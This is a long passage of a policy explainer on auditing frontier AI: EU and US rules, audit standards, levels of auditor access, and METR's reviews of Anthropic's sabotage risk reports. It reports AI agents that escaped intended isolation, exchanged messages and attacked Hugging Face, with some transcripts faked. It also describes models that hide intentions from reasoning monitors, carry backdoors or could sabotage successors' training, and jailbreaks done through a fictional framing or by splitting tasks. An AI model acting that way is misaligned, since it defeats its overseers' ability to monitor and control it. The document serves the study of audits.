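As a stopgap, notified bodies for products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products if their independence and in-house competence have already been checked. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble to the amendments, the stopgap lasts 18 months, which would end it six months before the rules for products begin, but the article itself sets only the application deadline.

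### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, is in this category. Developers must assess and reduce the risk that such a model will, for example, escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

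The text of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test a model before release, in addition to their own tests. The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines these evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it does not specify how large a fee creates financial dependence. A laboratory would probably qualify if it earned 5 per cent of its income from the developer, but probably not if it earned 80 per cent.

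Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most tests, about the same as the 30 days in the American government's voluntary reviews. Evaluators should also get enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few or no safeguards.

A developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the full process or was on the market before the code. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, pose no materially different danger and have no known differences likely to increase the risk. The exemption makes sense for a cheaper, weaker version of a flagship model, but a new flagship would rarely qualify because it would score higher. The developer makes the comparison itself but must justify it to the AI Office.

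A developer may also go ahead without outside testing if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as looking. The developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, since a developer could offer terms that few laboratories would accept and then report that it found nobody. The developer must explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions, so preventing abuse depends largely on how closely officials read the explanation. The code's first draft was stricter. According to The Decoder, it would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office.

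After release, signatories to the code must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. This part of the code gives developers no veto over unfavorable findings, whereas OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before it was published.

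All of this is evaluation rather than auditing, because the outsiders test the model and not whether the company follows its own safety procedures. Under the code, developers largely decide whether anyone outside checks those procedures too. Even for security, they need independent reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office is therefore mainly responsible for checking the companies. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €600 million, whereas the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. The fines are for breaking the Act,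 not the code, so a developer that rejects outside evaluators can still argue that it meets the Act's duties in another way. A developer that follows the code is not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The people who led the drafting of the code had called for 100 staff, and for recruitment and pay more like those of the UK's AI Security Institute.

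So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to say how many safety incidents had happened recently, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A recent audit report would already have given the Commission some of this information. In the same month a group of civil society organisations, politicians and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

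### Annual audits of the largest platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires an annual audit of whether they meet their duties under the law and keep any promises they have made under voluntary codes of conduct. Auditors must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that audit mandates like this one lay the foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry.

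Auditors can give one of three opinions. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about the benchmarks or suggests minor improvements. For any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them, according to the text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The Commission may then open an investigation.

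Big accounting firms did much of the auditing in the first round, whose reports came out in late 2024. KPMG audited TikTok. EY's clients included Google Search and Pinterest, according to the references in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). The firms used financial auditing methods and followed ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard. Auditors following it typically inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties, and repeat some checks themselves.

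*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked the same few obligations in the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok: that users can control how the platform recommends content to them, that minors see no advertisements based on profiling, and that advertisers do not target people by sensitive data such as religion or health. The auditors' methods differed considerably between reports, and the tests of AI systems lacked technical depth.

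Their main objection is that financial auditing assumes a fairly static system. If a payment needs two signatures in March, it will probably still need two in April unless someone changes the rule. A recommendation algorithm responds to each user and can behave differently from week to week, so a document describing how it works is weaker evidence of what it does. Solarova and colleagues cite research that used TikTok test accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34 per cent of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only confirmed that every video came with an explanation would have missed that these explanations were false.

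One proposal is for auditors to simulate users. To check compliance with the ban on profiling minors, an auditor might create 200 accounts registered to 15-year-olds, have half of them watch football videos and the other half watch make-up videos, and then show all of them the same neutral videos. If the football accounts still receive more advertisements for sports shoes, the platform is probably using their viewing history. The auditor needs the neutral videos because a sports advertisement beside a football video could have been chosen to match the video. Results can also depend on how the accounts are set up and how long each session lasts, so the auditor needs to control for both.

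The accountants' methods have some merit. A test with 200 fake teenage accounts shows only what happened to those accounts, while an engineer who reads the advertising code may be able to confirm that the system never looks up a minor's profile. The best audit would do both, and the law already allows this because platforms must give auditors access to their algorithms and test environments. The weakness that Solarova and colleagues found therefore lies mostly in how auditors used their access. Their study also covered only four services, and the audit firms were doing such audits for the first time.

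Sampling is another difficulty. If 5 per cent of a platform's moderation decisions are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. But if the platform gets every decision in Maltese wrong, and these make up one decision in a thousand, the same sample has only a 6 per cent chance of including one of them, so the auditor would have to sample each language separately. According to Solarova and colleagues, earlier analyses of the audit reports found that audit firms differed widely in how they drew samples and how much they disclosed about them, and that some relied heavily on data the platforms had reported about themselves.

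Auditors also have to decide what some of the obligations mean. The DSA requires platforms to explain the "most significant" criteria behind their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language", but defines neither phrase. One auditor might accept any explanation without jargon, while another might test it on a hundred users and fail the platform if half misunderstand it. A platform with the stricter auditor could get a worse opinion than a platform with a less clear explanation. A tally of positive and negative opinions therefore partly measures how strict the auditors were. Detailed common criteria would make the opinions easier to compare, but Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid rules could suit some platforms badly and fail to keep up with changes in the algorithms.

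The Commission's investigations can serve as a check on the auditors when both examined the same obligation over the same period. If an auditor passes a platform's advertising controls for one year and the Commission finds them in breach the next, the auditor may have missed something, or the platform may have changed its controls.

These audits will also influence how officials apply the AI Act. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, such as a chatbot inside a social network, the preamble to the 2026 amendments makes the platform's DSA risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing the system. The AI Office can still investigate separately, but officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other.

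## Which standards AI audits use

Audit opinions on online platforms are hard to compare, partly because auditors share few detailed criteria. The problem extends to audits of AI systems and companies, which can use a management-system standard, a risk framework, a product standard or the company's own safety promises. The main examples of all four let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

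### Management systems: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply the standard, whatever its industry or country, according to the certification firm SGS (2026).

One control in the standard's annex requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. Suppose a vendor of CV-ranking software has a written procedure for this. Engineers run each new version on 5,000 old applications, and a manager approves the release if the software agrees with human recruiters at least 70 per cent of the time. A certification auditor would read the procedure, pick a few releases, and check that the engineers ran the tests and the manager signed,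 but would not have to run the software. If the recruiters had favoured men, software that favoured men would pass the vendor's test, and the vendor could get its certificate.

Organisations can also leave out controls they consider unnecessary if they explain why in a document called a statement of applicability. Two certified companies may therefore have met different requirements, and a certificate may cover only one part of a company. A customer who wants to know which controls a company applied needs the statement as well as the certificate.

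An auditor can conclude from such an audit that the company has a working routine for managing AI within the certificate's scope. This is useful because a company that releases models without any agreed checks should fail. But the audit does not establish that any particular model is safe.

### Risk frameworks: the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible, "map" covers identifying what could go wrong, "measure" covers testing for it, and "manage" covers acting on the results. Under each function, NIST lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve.

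One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has shown the system to be safe, with no more remaining risk than the organisation tolerates. NIST does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Two hospitals could both achieve the outcome even if one accepts a program that misses one case of sepsis in 20 and the other accepts one that misses one in five.

An auditor can use the NIST framework to find gaps, such as a hospital's failure to decide how many missed cases it would accept. But the framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim to be "NIST compliant" unless they also know which outcomes the auditor checked and what level of risk the company chose to accept.

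### Product requirements: the European standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and for their makers. Harmonised standards are meant to turn these requirements into specifications that engineers can build to and auditors can check. A maker that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

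Most of the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act do not exist yet. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. It set a deadline of April 2025 and later moved it to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. By 21 October 2026 the two bodies had completed one harmonised standard and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which its author has since updated. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 in development for the responsible committee. Only one of the 18 gives a maker the presumption of compliance, and the others include documents such as a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI.

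The first European standard for high-risk AI products is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It covers only the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires, so it is mainly about how the products' makers are organised. The two bodies overstate its effect when they write "This standard changes everything" in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

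EN 18286 is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 for a maker that sells in Europe. BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the EU AI Act and found nothing in the standard on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. Article 17 also requires makers to monitor a product after sale, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to evaluate their organisation's performance. An auditor using EN 18286 could take a real complaint, such as one that CV-ranking software had rejected every applicant over 50, and check whether it reached the person who decides what to report to the regulator. Even if it did, the auditor could not conclude that the software treats older applicants fairly.

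The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, comes closer to that question. It requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to a summary by the German standards institute DIN. The vendor might promise that its software will select older applicants at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for younger ones, or no less than 50 per cent. An auditor could fail a vendor that set no figure or missed its own, but the draft sets no minimum. The German public consultation on the draft closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the final text may differ.

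CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure, a step they call exceptional and temporary. If the national members support a draft at the consultation stage, the bodies can publish it without the usual final vote and deal with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This is reasonable given how late the standards are, but auditors could spend years using a test that critics had already shown to be weak.

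### The company's own safety framework

The European Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Auditors of frontier developers therefore have to rely largely on the developer's own safety framework, and Illinois will make this compulsory in 2028.

These frameworks typically have two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers. The company assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outside assessors can check the company's claims at either stage.

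The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Such a model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. An auditor can establish whether OpenAI ran its tests before the release, who reviewed the results, and whether the promised filters were working at release. It is much harder to establish whether the safeguards were sufficient, because someone has to decide, for example, whether filters that miss 3 of 100 dangerous requests in a test are good enough.

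The company can also change the criteria. The same version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. An auditor therefore has to find out which version applied when each model was released, and readers should check what changed between versions.

Vague promises are also easier to keep than precise ones. A developer that commits to stopping 99 per cent of dangerous requests and stops 98 per cent fails its audit, while a competitor that commits to "appropriate" filters and stops 80 per cent may pass. Once audits are compulsory, developers will have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies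 write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside auditor who works from the company's framework takes over the grading, but the company still writes the tests.

### Standards for the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the auditors themselves, specifically the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which forbids them to sell consultancy on such systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on what auditors must know about AI and how to work out the time an audit needs. For instance, a certifier could not send its information security team to audit a hospital's AI unless the team also understood AI. Because the standard covers audits of management systems, it does not qualify anyone to test what a model can do, such as whether it can help to make a nerve agent.

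AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce hosted the public launch in San Diego and announced "a new standard for independent evaluations" on its event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 covers the evaluator's independence, its access to the system, and what it discloses. METR's review of GPT-5 illustrates why evaluators want agreed terms on all three. The review depended on OpenAI's approval and on statements METR could not check, and readers can allow for these limits only because METR disclosed them.

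Governments have also begun to write guidance for outside evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, recommends that evaluators state which risks they tested for and what kind of user the test represents. A model that refuses nearly every dangerous request from ordinary users may still comply with a skilled attacker, so a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of user the test represented.

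### Little agreement in the research literature

Researchers are far from sharing common criteria for audits that examine how AI systems connect with their surroundings. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on such audits and found more than 28 different approaches, from scorecards and simulations to mobile apps, meant to assess 33 different qualities. The average document covers seven qualities and one covers 18. Fewer than 5 per cent refer to an established standard or certification.

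The documents most often assess technical performance (69 per cent), followed by transparency (57 per cent). Only 10 per cent assess compatibility, meaning whether the connected parts work together, although the review selected documents for their interest in such connections. Some documents measure a model but present the results as findings about a whole system. One is presented as an audit of systems that classify melanomas, but it measures only the model's accuracy. If a clinic's software cropped the edges off each photograph before the model received it, that audit would miss the problem.

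Over half of the documents do not specify who the auditor is. About two-thirds assign the work to several roles, often including the system's developers, and it is usually unclear who leads the audit or is responsible for its conclusion. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must first complete training in the industry's quality management standard.

Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024 and excluded ISO and IEEE standards. Their review therefore largely omits commercial certification, and practitioners may agree more than researchers do. Most of the documents are proposals, so the variety partly reflects researchers trying out ideas. Still, a law requiring "an AI audit" without naming criteria would let companies choose among dozens of quite different exercises.

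### How an audit can meet a standard and miss its purpose

Having a standard is not enough either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies ASB 018, an American standard for testing software that analyses crime-scene DNA. The software compares a sample with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. A ratio of 1,000 supports the prosecution, and a ratio of 0.001 supports the defence. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say investigators have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

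A forensic laboratory must test such a program before using it in real cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. They found five test reports in a public repository, all on STRmix: two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They searched each report for passages that could satisfy each requirement in ASB 018. All five reports could count as compliant, but all five fell short of what the standard is supposed to achieve.

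The clearest example is the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample, which STRmix needs and analysts often get wrong. In the second New York audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and in several of these the software then wrongly excluded a contributor. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories avoided the problem by giving the software the correct number, which nobody knows in a real case. ASB 018 allows this because it treats accuracy and user input as separate items, so a laboratory can measure accuracy with only correct inputs and then vary the inputs without measuring accuracy.

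ASB 018 also describes validation as testing against "predetermined specifications", but does not require laboratories to write any. In Maryland, the software wrongly included up to 1.3 per cent of people who had not contributed and missed up to 16 per cent of those who had. The laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected". If the laboratory had set a limit of 10 per cent for missed contributors beforehand, the software would have failed.

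The requirement to perform "sufficient" studies is just as loose. To test how much results vary when the software runs repeatedly on the same sample, Maryland used one sample with four contributors and New York's second audit used eight samples with two to five contributors, but neither explained why that number of samples was enough.

The most serious gap is the lack of limits on use. The standard was meant to make laboratories find out which kinds of sample the software handles badly and stop using it on them, but none of the five reports set such a limit. One New York report called the false positives "not a failure of STRmix", and the Colorado report advised analysts to be cautious. The standard refers to "limitations" without defining the word or requiring laboratories to state any.

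In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had validated. A defendant cannot argue that a sample was out of range if the laboratory never set one. In another case, the judge counted compliance with ASB 018 and a similar set of guidelines in favour of admitting the evidence. Meeting a standard can therefore make a weak audit more persuasive in court.

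Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, and an official assessor might be stricter. Two of the researchers frequently testify as experts in cases involving this kind of evidence. They had only five of the roughly 100 reports that probably exist. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. The study therefore establishes what ASB 018 allows, but is weaker evidence of how most laboratories behave. Still, if laboratories could meet the standard with tests they had finished before it existed, it probably required little.

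### Fixed rules or broad principles

Some people would replace words like "consider" and "address" with fixed rules. Khoa Lam and colleagues, who have carried out hiring audits in New York City, argue that auditors should be able to verify or observe each criterion, and so form an unambiguous opinion on whether the company meets it. With such criteria, two auditors should reach the same result, and a regulator can recognise a bad audit without repeating it. Fixed rules also help an honest auditor whose client wants a better result, because they leave less to negotiate.

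Supporters of broad principles reply that a rule covers only the problems its writers foresaw. New York's bias metric covers sex and race, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 without affecting the result. Companies also design around rules. American accounting rules once let a company keep certain partnerships off its balance sheet if outsiders supplied at least 3 per cent of the capital, and Enron built partnerships around that figure to hide its debts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. AI also changes faster than standards bodies can write rules. An auditor with a general duty to judge whether a system is safe can investigate dangers that nobody knew about when the standard was written.

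But that auditor has to be skilled and independent, and AI auditing has few settled methods to rely on. A principle can also be interpreted leniently. If "adequate safeguards" can mean almost anything, a company can pass by choosing an auditor who is easily satisfied.

Government evaluators have the same disagreement on a smaller scale. Participants at a meeting summarised by UK AISI thought a common report template could be useful, but left open how flexible it should be, given how much evaluations vary.

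Jin and colleagues suggest that a standard should specify who does each task, the minimum work, and the steps that later steps depend on, but be flexible about other things. ASB 018 could require each laboratory to state its own maximum error rate before testing, and to list the kinds of sample on which the software exceeded it, without imposing one maximum on every laboratory.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires frontier developers to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns this broad commitment into a detailed checklist, based on the code's wording, related law and the practice of other safety-critical industries. An auditor could check without much argument whether a named person is responsible for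 assurance and has the staff and computing power to do the job. The code also requires a "healthy risk culture", and assessing that will always take judgement.

This compromise works well for procedures but does not settle how much risk is acceptable. A laboratory could announce in advance that it will accept software that misses 30 per cent of contributors, and then pass an audit against that limit. When other people bear the harm, the company should not make the final decision on the limit, and a private auditor has no obvious authority to set one. The remaining candidates are regulators and standards bodies, which have mostly declined to set limits.

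It also matters who writes the standards. Jin and colleagues want defence lawyers to help write forensic standards, because laboratories naturally prefer flexibility. In Europe, a special task group is meant to bring more interests into the work on AI standards. Outsiders may still find that work hard to follow. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

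## What auditors may see and how much confidence an audit can give

Even a strict standard does little good if the auditor cannot check whether the company meets it. An auditor of a frontier developer may want to examine the model, read the company's records and interview its staff, and each can reveal problems that the others don't.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. This can reveal that a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent will explain it if the user asks for a scene in a novel. But when the chatbot refuses, the auditor cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because someone who stole a copy of the model could run it without the filter.

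Grey-box access adds some of what the company withholds from its customers, such as a version of the model without filters or the unedited reasoning the model writes before answering. With the filters off, the auditor can see whether the model itself would give the recipe. The auditor could still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. If a model writes insecure code only when the prompt contains one particular nine-digit number, the auditor would have to try up to a billion numbers to find it.

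White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and lets the auditor retrain the model. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking problems, and the developer describes it as a weak hacker. If the auditor retrains it briefly on a few dozen solved examples and it then solves 70 per cent, it probably had most of the skill before the retraining. But no examination of this model can reveal that the company is running a more dangerous one it never mentioned.

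People define levels of auditor access differently. Brundage and colleagues still call access black-box when the auditor can read the model's reasoning and turn off some filters. Readers can learn little from the label alone, so an audit report should list what the auditor could see and do.

### Access to the company

An auditor can learn from documents that a company has no rule about who may approve a release, but needs other evidence to tell whether staff follow the rules that do exist.

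Logs are better evidence of what people and machines did. They might show that a model went on sale two days before its safety tests finished. But they leave out whatever nobody recorded, and they can be false, so an auditor who trusts them without checking may reconstruct events that never happened. In August 2026 METR reported on six unpaid days it had spent at OpenAI investigating an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were fake, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

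Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, such as a manager telling a team to skip a test, but employees can't describe a secret project they have never heard of. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He is exaggerating, but an auditor with that many documents does need someone to explain which ones matter.

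### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more, spend longer on the audit and accept fewer claims without checking them. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and carelessness, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits should also catch companies that deliberately deceive their auditors.

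| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside; a few internal documents | Skills that take expert effort to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some internals of the main systems; safety documents, incident records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
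| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models in full, training data, computing records and all relevant staff | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous skills, tries to get past the safeguards, and interviews a few key people. The auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It mostly has to believe what the company tells it, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not be called an audit in some other fields.

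An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. For example, it could send the same 5,000 prompts to the audited model and the customer-facing model and compare how often each gives a particular answer. It might conclude that it reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its release procedure for this model.

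AAL-3 adds compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips were doing, so that the auditor can conclude that no secret training run exceeded an agreed size. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, and its records account for 92 per cent of their use. The other 8 per cent is equivalent to 8,000 chips, which could perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is enough to train a model as large as those covered by the Illinois audit law, so a developer with fairly good records could still hide a frontier model.

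AAL-4 auditors assume that well-funded people are trying to cheat them. Several teams would work independently, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer bounties to employees who report hidden computing power. They might conclude that a company respected an agreed limit on training AI for dangerous skills, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

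They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Each level costs more than the last, and the dates they gave for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments beginning soon.

Many outside tests are too short even for AAL-1. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long testers had before various releases. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for dangerous biological knowledge over eight days in April 2026. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

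### How a true finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which a true finding about one part of a company misleads readers about the whole.

Portfolio blindness means auditing a company's most visible AI system and overlooking its others. For example, an auditor might find that a company's public chatbot refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. The company may also have given a research partner a version that refuses almost nothing, and its own engineers may use one that can run commands on the company's servers. The 99 per cent figure is correct for the public chatbot but doesn't cover the other two systems.

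Configuration drift, meaning changes to a system's settings over time, makes a finding out of date. For example, an auditor might test a filter in March, when it blocks any answer it estimates is more than 10 per cent likely to be dangerous. If students complain in April that it blocks their chemistry homework, and engineers raise the limit to 40 per cent, customers can then get answers that the auditor never saw.

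Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse to write a program that steals passwords, yet agree in three separate chats to write one that reads a browser's files, one that compresses data and one that sends data to another computer. Software that splits a job into steps and combines the answers could then build the program the model refused to write. An auditor who tests only the model may instead overestimate the risk, because a model with alarming skills may pose little risk inside a system that controls it well.

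A company has mismatched security boundaries if it protects its chatbot well but poorly protects the servers that store the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

They propose auditing the company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This would prevent many abstraction errors, but it would leave less time for each system. An auditor with ten weeks and ten systems has a week for each, which is no more than testers of single models get today. A simpler safeguard is for the audit report to list the versions and settings that the auditor tested, and the assumptions under which the findings apply to the rest of the company. Readers could then see that the March result does not cover the April filter.

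### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which was written by Anthropic's own researchers. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not quite negligible. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding backdoors in code or corrupting its successors' training data. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals.

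Anthropic gave METR's reviewers its full Summer 2025 sabotage risk report, a critique by an internal team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. The reviewers then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which their judgement would depend, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

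One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. If a model loses points whenever it writes that it is going to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing it down, and people who monitor its reasoning will see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When the reviewers asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing the finished model would probably not have uncovered this, because the mistake was in Anthropic's account of how it had trained the model.

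METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its final review raised three significant problems, down from six in an earlier draft. Two were about concealment, because the model might have learned to hide bad intentions, or to recognise tests, without reasoning about it in writing. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity an act of sabotage would require. If corrupting training data took only a few simple steps, the model's weakness at complex tasks would not prevent it.

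The reviewers wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. They could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, which were part of the case that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable. They also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, so readers cannot judge them. The review covered only sabotage by the model, so it does not show that Opus 4 is safe in other respects, such as whether it might help a novice make a biological weapon.

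In February 2026, Anthropic again invited METR to review a similar report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. The review took three weeks and involved over two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but the reviewers would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use is reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but that evidence isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release one.

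METR particularly criticized how Anthropic had estimated the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. The reviewers thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Anthropic also told the reviewers privately that one of its experiments, on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. These problems had probably made the model look more dangerous than it was, but they made the reviewers slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

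No published audit appears to have reached AAL-2 by early December 2026. The 2025 review lasted about ten weeks, which may be long enough for AAL-2, but that level also calls for interviews across several departments and for the auditor to repeat some of the company's tests. Later reviews have not become steadily deeper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight".

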